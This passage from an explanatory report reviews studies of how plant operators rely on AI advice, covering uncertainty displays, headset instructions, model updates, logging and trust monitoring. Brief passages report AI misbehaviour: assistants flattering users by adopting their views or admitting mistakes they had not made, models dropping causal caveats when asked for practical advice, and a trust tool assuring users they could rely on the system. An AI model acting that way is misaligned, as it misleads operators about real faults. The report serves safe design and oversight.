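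An assistant's agreement with a detector is weaker evidence than it appears if the assistant has already read the detector's output. An operator who saw Sonnet 5 repeat the detector's false alarm could think that two systems had independently found a fault. It would be safer to have the assistant diagnose the pump from the readings and store its answer before it receives the detector's output.

### Uncertainty in words

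An assistant can also express doubt in words. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), cites an experiment by another Kim and colleagues (2024) in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but…" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. As with numerical scores, the phrase is useful only if answers with it are wrong more often than answers without it. If the assistant adds it to every answer, operators will learn to skip it.

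Villavicencio and colleagues tested how detailed an AI's display of uncertainty should be. They asked 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, four of which the AI answered incorrectly. A quarter of the participants saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading over individual words with high uncertainty. All participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

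| | Agreed with the AI | Right answers | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading made them agree with the AI more often, and this effect did not depend significantly on whether the AI was right. Scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers, but people who saw these scores also followed fewer links and searched the web less than people who saw no uncertainty information. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. In a plant, an operator might study the scores beside each step of a diagnosis instead of inspecting the pump.

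The shading used the probability that the model gave each word, while the other two displays used the model's ratings of itself. A low word probability may only mean that the model could have written "worn" instead of "damaged". The researchers used an older, smaller model (GPT-4o mini) and did not select answers for the quality of their scores, so better scores might have helped more. Even so, a plant shouldn't assume that more detailed information about uncertainty will make operators more careful.

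### Wrong instructions in a headset

Some assistants give instructions through an augmented-reality headset, which overlays text and markers on the equipment. People may question these instructions less than a chatbot's. In *From Following to Understanding* (2025), all 16 participants reported being sceptical of text from systems like ChatGPT but did not express similar scepticism about the headset's instructions. The paper suggests that the overlays seemed to belong to the physical task, and that the lack of visible sources may have encouraged people to accept them uncritically.

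The master's thesis *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026) tested the effect of wrong instructions. Eighteen volunteers mixed coloured liquids on a laboratory rig with pumps and sensors, built to resemble an industrial machine. For each step, they could ask a language-model assistant or read a manual in a headset. In the first of three tasks, the assistant gave plausible but wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps. The manual was always right, and the headset showed the relevant page next to the assistant's answer.

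Eleven of the 18 participants followed at least one wrong instruction, and four followed all three. Overall, participants followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions (39%), even though the correct page was in view.

People who trusted the assistant more followed more wrong instructions. It is unclear whether trust led them to follow the instructions, because Rejc used trust ratings from after the task, when people who had caught the errors had reason to lower theirs. The 11 who followed wrong instructions also did worse on the next two tasks, when all the assistant's instructions were right, but this may only be because they found the work harder.

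Rejc also measured eye movements. Across the three tasks, people with higher trust spent more time looking at the assistant's chat window and less at the manual. But looking time did not predict who followed wrong instructions. In the first task, people who followed them looked at the manual for an average of 333 seconds, compared with 289 seconds for those who didn't. As in Reichenbach's experiment, people could look at the right information and still miss the contradiction. Total looking time also can't show whether someone compared the two sources at the three steps that mattered.

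Trust fell from 3.1 to 2.6 out of 5 after the first task and did not recover, although the assistant's guidance was correct for the next 34 steps. In Reichenbach's experiment, trust returned after about 20 correct diagnoses. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and there were only 18 people, but a plant should not expect a period of correct guidance to restore trust automatically after a bad first week.

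*AI Personas in Highly Regulated Environments* (Vasiliu and Guarese, 2026) is one of the few studies with working operators. Experienced staff at a pharmaceutical manufacturer followed maintenance instructions from a voice assistant, which spoke either like a friendly colleague or tersely, as if it were the machine itself. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions, though comments suggested that people second-guessed the terse one more. The researchers also gave participants a "secure password" at the start of each task, and nearly all of them spoke it aloud when the assistant later requested it.

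The password protected nothing, and nobody had told participants to keep it secret, so complying was not clearly a mistake. The paper also gives no sample size. But the result fits Vasiliu and Guarese's point that operators trust tools endorsed by their company a good deal from the start.

### Chat against a dashboard

A chat interface can make an explanation easier to find without making it easier to check. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with some background in AI reviewed 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The AI was wrong on six of them. One group saw only the AI's verdicts, another could explore explanations on a dashboard, and a third could ask a language model about the same kinds of explanation.

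| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements corrected after right advice | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Right judgements kept despite wrong advice | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy, but they also led people to abandon right judgements. People with the chat kept only about one in nine of their right judgements, and their final accuracy was close to the 70% they would have got by always following the AI. A satisfaction survey would still have favoured the chat, because its users rated the explanations as slightly more useful than the dashboard group did (4.10 against 3.90) and reported practically the same trust (4.23 against 4.20).

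The gap between chat and dashboard is less certain than the paper's very low p-values suggest. The tests compare all three groups at once rather than just these two, and their results look too strong for 57 people whose scores varied so much. With about 19 people in each group, the difference between 0.29 and 0.11 could be chance. The drop from 0.57 to 0.11 is less likely to be.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent sentences made people less likely to look at the raw data. A plant could keep the dashboard and link to it from the chat, so that an operator who asks about vibration sees the trace itself.

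### How the assistant should behave

These results support some rules for what the assistant writes. None of the experiments tested the rules with working operators, and most of the support comes from tests of the models alone:

| Behaviour | Example for the pump | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Separate measurements from inferences | "Measured: vibration peak at 80 hertz. Inferred: damage to the outer ring." | Kim (models); Nguyen and colleagues (people with AI background, indirectly) |
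| Name missing evidence | "No oil sample since March." | Okumura (models) |
| Report disagreement between sources | "Detector: bearing fault, 35%. Assistant's reading of the trace: sound." | Kim (models) |
| Keep a warning when the operator objects without new evidence | "The warning stands until someone takes a handheld reading." | Earlier tests of chatbots (models) |
| State when a question is outside the limits | "No assessment: the detector is not validated on gearboxes." | A design rule from the operating limits |

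To separate measurements from inferences, the software should copy each reading, with its time and sensor name, directly from the plant's database instead of having the language model reproduce it.

Language models can fail to mention gaps in the evidence when a user asks for advice. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models business data that showed a correlation but could not establish causation. The models pointed this out in 92% to 100% of answers when the prompt asked for an academic assessment, but in only 7% to 18% when it asked for practical advice about the same data. A short request to reconsider the causal relationships led the models to restore the caveat in 71% to 100% of cases.

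Operators will nearly always ask the assistant what to do. Suppose scrap fell last month after the crew lowered the furnace temperature, but the steel supplier also changed. The assistant may recommend keeping the lower temperature without mentioning the supplier. The software could automatically send a follow-up like Okumura's before displaying an answer. The answer should identify the specific gap in the evidence, such as the change of supplier, because operators would soon ignore a general warning that correlation does not prove causation.

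Language models can give way to the user, so it matters whether an assistant maintains its warnings. Kim cites studies in which assistants adopted users' stated preferences and sometimes admitted mistakes they had not made. If an operator types "it's just the loose sensor again", an assistant that agrees would reinforce the kind of harmless explanation that Enbridge's control room accepted for 17 hours. The detector's alarm should therefore stay on the main display, where nothing in the chat can clear it. But an assistant can also be too firm, as Opus 5.5 was when it rejected all 15 of the specialist's corrections. Engineers should use scripted objections to test that the assistant keeps its warning when the operator offers only an opinion and changes it when the operator provides a real reading showing that the bearing is sound.

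Fixed rules outside the language model should enforce the operating limits, because the model can write a plausible paragraph about a gearbox even if no one has validated the detector there. These rules can check the machine and its running state, and replace the diagnosis with "No assessment" if either is outside the limits. Even within the limits, an assistant should only advise at first, since the agents in RISE's simulated kiln missed a drifting sensor while staying within their permitted actions.

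A plant can test the display with its own operators by giving one group the merged paragraph and another the separate version with sources. The planted errors should include a maintenance note from the wrong pump and a statement by the assistant that contradicts a correct detector. Engineers should record whether operators reject the whole answer or find the part that is wrong, because an operator who rejects a correct alarm along with a misplaced maintenance note misses the failing bearing.

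## Watching reliance after the system goes live

A launch test describes one crew using one version of the software on one set of machines. Over the following months, operators get used to the system, experienced analysts leave, sensors and bearings wear, and the supplier updates the model. Any of these changes can make the results out of date.

### When a more accurate model makes results worse

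An update can do harm even if it makes the model more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* with a web game in which online workers labelled objects as defective or not. An AI called Marvin recommended a label for each object. Workers could accept it, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the game compute the correct label for no pay. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as failing on every blue square.

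Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update made Marvin 85% accurate. For some workers, it now failed on only part of the old pattern, such as small blue squares, and they did better than workers who got no update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. They did worse than if there had been no update, because they had to learn a new pattern.

Keeping an old habit after an update can greatly reduce a worker's earnings. Before the update, a worker who knows the error pattern accepts 80 right labels in every 100 and earns 320 cents. Suppose all 15 of the new version's errors fall outside the old pattern. A worker who keeps to the old habit still accepts 80 labels, but 15 of them are wrong, so the worker earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, compared with 100 cents for accepting every label.

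Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update fits what people have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

Engineers can calculate this by running both versions of the bearing detector on the same confirmed cases. If the old version is right on 180 of 200 and the new one on 186, including 168 that the old version also got right, the score is 168 ÷ 180, or 0.93. The update corrects 18 errors and adds 12. If most of the new errors are on slow pumps, where operators have stopped taking handheld readings, the plant should resume those readings before it installs the update.

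Developers can also train for compatibility with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues tried this on predictions of reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults. They could make updates somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy more. Without the penalty, compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Those scores compare a model trained on 200 examples with one trained on 5,000, so a routine update should usually disrupt less.

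The game experiment is old, and its workers could not judge the objects themselves. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) later tested real models in *What Lies Beneath?*, asking 252 people online to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs. In each of eight trials, participants got search results from either an old face-recognition model or a much better one, without knowing which. They then judged whether the model had changed since the previous trial, and were right 48.87% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of cases where there was one and 62% where there wasn't.

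The new model's results included 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the old model. But the share of available matches that participants found rose only from 56% to 63%, and their positive identifications were correct no more often. Because the models alternated at random, participants had little chance to form habits that an update could break. The study shows that people can fail to notice an update and gain little from it, but it doesn't repeat the 2019 result.

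Mohanty and colleagues also let ten regular users of a photo-identification site switch openly between the models for two weeks. The users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19. One user found a match with the old model that the new one missed. Because the users knew only that one model was new, they formed conflicting theories about what each model based its matches on. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. A notice of "improved accuracy" could encourage this misplaced trust. A more useful notice would name the conditions in which the new version does better or worse. The plant should repeat the reliance test in those conditions.

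### What to log

To notice changes that nobody announces, the plant needs a record of each case:

| Entry | Example for the pump |
|---|---|
| Advice and software version | "Outer ring damaged", version 4.2 |
| Confidence | 35% |
| Checks made | Handheld vibration reading, with the value |
| Final action | Operator sent a fitter |
| Later truth | Fitter found a damaged outer ring |
| Reason for inspection | Alarm, random sample, planned stop or breakdown |

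The entry for what was later found to be true often has to stay open for weeks. When a pump seizes, engineers should go back and fill in this entry for the days when the detector raised no alarm. They should leave planted errors out of the calculations.

Each month, engineers can calculate four ratios from the cases whose truth they know:

- **model accuracy** = right advice ÷ all advice
- **acceptance of right advice** = right advice accepted ÷ all right advice
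- **acceptance of wrong advice** = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice
- **check rate** = cases with the required readings ÷ all cases

These are cruder than the two shares from the launch test, because the log doesn't record what the operator would have decided alone. For alarms, engineers should also track the predictive value and the number of missed faults. They should then split the figures by shift, fault type and software version:

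| Pattern | Likely explanation | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy steady, checks falling, more wrong advice accepted | Over-trust | Show operators recent errors and restore the checks |
| Model accuracy steady, less right advice accepted | Under-trust, or no time or staff to act | Read the recorded reasons for overrides |
| Model accuracy falling, acceptance steady | A failing model that operators haven't noticed | Restrict the advice and test sensors and software |
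| Model accuracy falling, less wrong advice accepted | A failing model that operators are working around | The same, and ask operators what they have noticed |
| One shift differs from the others on the same machines | Training, staffing or local habits | Talk to that shift |

These explanations are starting points. A crew may accept more wrong advice because the errors have become harder to spot, even if its trust hasn't changed.

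### A steady acceptance rate

Many dashboards would show only how often operators accept the advice. Here is a plant where that figure stays at 90% for four months, with the truth established for every case:

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Accepted | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |
| Right | 184 (92%) | 178 (89%) | 168 (84%) | 156 (78%) |
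| Right and accepted | 172 | 167 | 158 | 147 |
| Wrong and accepted | 8 | 13 | 22 | 33 |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | 50% | 59% | 69% | 75% |

Four times as many errors reach the equipment in April as in January. If operators had kept accepting 93% of correct advice and 50% of incorrect advice, their overall acceptance would have fallen to about 84% as the model became less accurate. A steady acceptance rate is therefore reassuring only if the model's accuracy is also steady.

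The fall in accuracy is too large to be chance, but chance could still explain the rise in acceptance of wrong advice, because January had only 16 wrong recommendations. Splitting April's 44 errors among three shifts and four fault types would leave an average of fewer than four in each group. Engineers should therefore combine several months of data before they compare crews, but they should investigate the model without waiting for that data.

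### The cases nobody checks

In practice, the plant wouldn't know the equipment's true condition in every case. Nobody opens a pump to inspect it when the operator accepts advice that it can keep running, or when the detector is silent and the operator does nothing. The plant mostly investigates disagreements and breakdowns.

At the plant in the table, the number of wrong recommendations rose from 16 in January to 44 in April, and most of the additional errors were among recommendations that operators accepted. If the plant had investigated only the 20 recommendations that operators rejected each month, it would have found 8 wrong ones in January and 11 in April, and the increase would have looked small.

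The remedy is to inspect a random sample of accepted cases. Software should draw the sample, because fitters would tend to choose machines that are easy to reach or already look suspicious. If possible, the person inspecting the machine shouldn't know what the system advised. The size of the sample depends on how common errors are:

| Share of accepted cases that are wrong | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error | Cases needed to estimate the share to within half its value |
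|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 62 |
| 10% | 29 | 139 |
| 5% | 59 | 292 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,522 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 15,400 |

The second column uses the same calculation as the launch test with planted errors. The third column is 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m², where p is the error rate and the margin m is half of p. For example, measuring an error rate of 10% to within about 5 percentage points either way would take 139 cases.

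A monthly check can use fewer cases if it only has to warn of a large change. If the plant inspected 30 of the 180 accepted recommendations and investigated whenever four or more were wrong, it would investigate in about 3% of months like January and 85% of months like April.

Silent machine-days are much harder to sample because, at the sensitive setting, only about one in 1,000 has a missed fault. A 95% chance of finding one would take about 3,000 handheld readings, or 250 hours at five minutes each. It is more efficient to take most readings where missed faults are most likely. Suppose that in 10,000 silent machine-days, the 1,000 with scores just below the threshold contain eight of the ten missed faults. Then 300 readings from that group would find 2.4 faults on average, compared with 0.3 from a sample of all silent days. Engineers can multiply the number found by 1,000 ÷ 300 to estimate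 the group's total, which gives eight on average. Some readings should still come from the lowest scores, because a failed sensor may make every bearing look healthy.

Planned stops also provide evidence with little extra work, since a fitter who is replacing a seal can record the state of the bearing. But machines due for a stop may be older than the rest, so these records can't replace the random sample.

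### Estimating trust while people work

Monthly ratios come too late to stop an operator from following bad advice. Some researchers have therefore built systems that estimate in real time whether a person trusts the AI too much, and intervene if so.

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) infer over-trust from what people do. If someone uses the automation on a task that they would do better themselves, their system counts a sign of over-trust. It gives a warning when it counts a sign on the current task and on at least one of the previous two.

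They tested the rule online with a simulated drone that looked for potholes at up to 30 points along a road. At each point, participants chose between automatic inspection and looking at the image themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather but 50% in bad weather. The researchers designed the images so that people would be right more than 75% of the time. An indicator always showed the current reliability. Depending on the group, the warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea."

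Among the study's 116 participants, those who got no warning kept using the automatic inspection in bad weather, even though the indicator showed that its reliability had dropped. Warnings changed people's choices, and one warned group was significantly better than the unwarned group at telling damaged road from sound road. A warning at the right moment may therefore work where a permanent display doesn't, although the experiment covered only over-trust.

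Applying the rule requires knowing whether the person or the automation would do better on the task at hand. Okamura and Yamada knew this because they controlled the weather and the images. Plant staff might know it for start-ups, where their records show that the detector is poor. They wouldn't know it after a sensor had drifted unnoticed, which is when a warning would be most useful. The rule also counts every use of the automation as a sign of trust, so it would give the wrong result for an operator who follows the detector because there is no time to take a reading.

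Asking people how much they trust the system avoids that mistake, but Okamura and Yamada consider questionnaires too intrusive for real work. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an assistant that adapted its behaviour to the user's trust improved decisions and reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, but the researchers had given it the user's trust level after each interaction. Simple rules for inferring trust from past interactions did not reliably identify when trust was high or low.

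### CRiDiT and the trust gap

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, published in September, estimate both sides and subtract:

gap = estimated human trust − estimated trustworthiness of the system

The trust and trustworthiness estimates both run from 0 to 1. Trust that exceeds trustworthiness by more than a small threshold counts as over-trust, and trust that falls short by more than the same amount counts as under-trust. The trust estimate gives about 85% of its weight to whether the person accepts the system's answers and the rest to ratings after each answer. The trustworthiness estimate changes when a human observer records that the system has done something well or badly. In one session, the observer introduced a flaw that lowered trustworthiness from 0.73 to 0.49 while estimated trust stayed at 0.876, so the gap rose to 0.38. Trust fell one step later, after the participant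 saw the flawed answer.

Ding and colleagues tested CRiDiT with 15 people who used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 steps altogether. The trial revealed several problems:

- **Starting value.** The system's trustworthiness started at 0.925, its score on a general-knowledge benchmark, while participants' estimated trust averaged 0.658. Every session therefore began in "under-trust", before anyone had used the chatbot.
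- **Frequency.** The gap was outside the limits in 71.5% of steps, partly because the thresholds were only 0.06 to 0.08.
- **Effect of warnings.** When CRiDiT displayed only its standard warning about over-trust, estimated trust didn't change in 21 of 26 steps.
- **Response to flaws.** Estimated trust also stayed the same after 16 of 25 occasions on which the system's performance got worse.

Corrected answers narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust, partly because CRiDiT counts a correction as evidence that the system is trustworthy. The narrower gap therefore doesn't show that participants' trust became more accurate.

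Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the formulas behind the two estimates, and present the study as a test of the software rather than of its users. For a plant, the main danger is a confident message based on a wrong estimate. CRiDiT responded to under-trust with a message that the system "performs well in general" and that participants could rely on it. A similar message from a bearing detector, based on a benchmark score, could persuade an operator to ignore a justified doubt about a gearbox.

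An error of 0.1 in either estimate would also be enough to cross the threshold, so operators would get many false warnings about their own trust and might learn to ignore them. At this stage, a plant would do better to use these estimates in the background, for example to choose extra cases for inspection, and to limit live warnings to conditions where it has measured poor detector performance. Continuous monitoring of individuals could also make operators behave as they think managers want.

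### Repeated use and loss of skill

Trust can rise simply because people have spent time with a system. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), 12 teams' trust in an AI teammate rose significantly over three sessions, although a hidden person was controlling the "AI". The increase alone doesn't show whether their trust had become more accurate.

Few trials are designed to find out. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose measuring separate effects, which these invented accuracy figures for a pump crew illustrate:

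| Crew after six months | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Has never used the detector | 76% |
| Uses it for the first time today | 88% |
| Has used it throughout | 84% |
| Has used it throughout, but it is off today | 70% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 12 points (88 − 76). The habituation effect is a loss of 4 points (84 − 88), perhaps because the crew now checks less. The overall benefit is therefore 8 points. Wang and Baiocchi's "skilling effect" is a loss of 6 points (70 − 76), meaning the crew has become worse at working without the AI. A trial that reported only the overall benefit would miss this decline.

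Wang and Baiocchi recommend separating the effects by randomly assigning people to always have the system, never have it, start using it at different times or lose it at different times. A plant could do this with recorded cases or a simulator, since it shouldn't switch off alarms on running pumps. The design assumes that the model doesn't change during the trial, so an update would confuse the results.

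There is less evidence on loss of skill than the frequent warnings about it suggest. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, identify it as a risk in several fields, including office work and education, but they draw on existing literature and report no new measurements. Wang and Baiocchi offer a way to measure skill loss but no results from real workers. Neither source shows how quickly an operator who relies on a detector will lose the ability to diagnose a bearing fault.

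A plant can measure this itself if operators judge a random tenth of cases before they see the advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, the plant needs about 290 such judgements in each period. An operator who gets ten recommendations a week would make only about 50 a year, so the plant would have to combine the results of a whole crew or have operators diagnose recorded cases without help every few months. New hires should take part from the start, since they may never have worked without the detector and so have no earlier skill to compare with.

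The operating limits can also become less effective if operators lose skill. In the earlier example, withholding the 200 least certain recommendations reduced errors only if operators got more than 70% of those cases right. If their accuracy later drops below 70%, the plant needs to give them more practice or stop withholding the advice.
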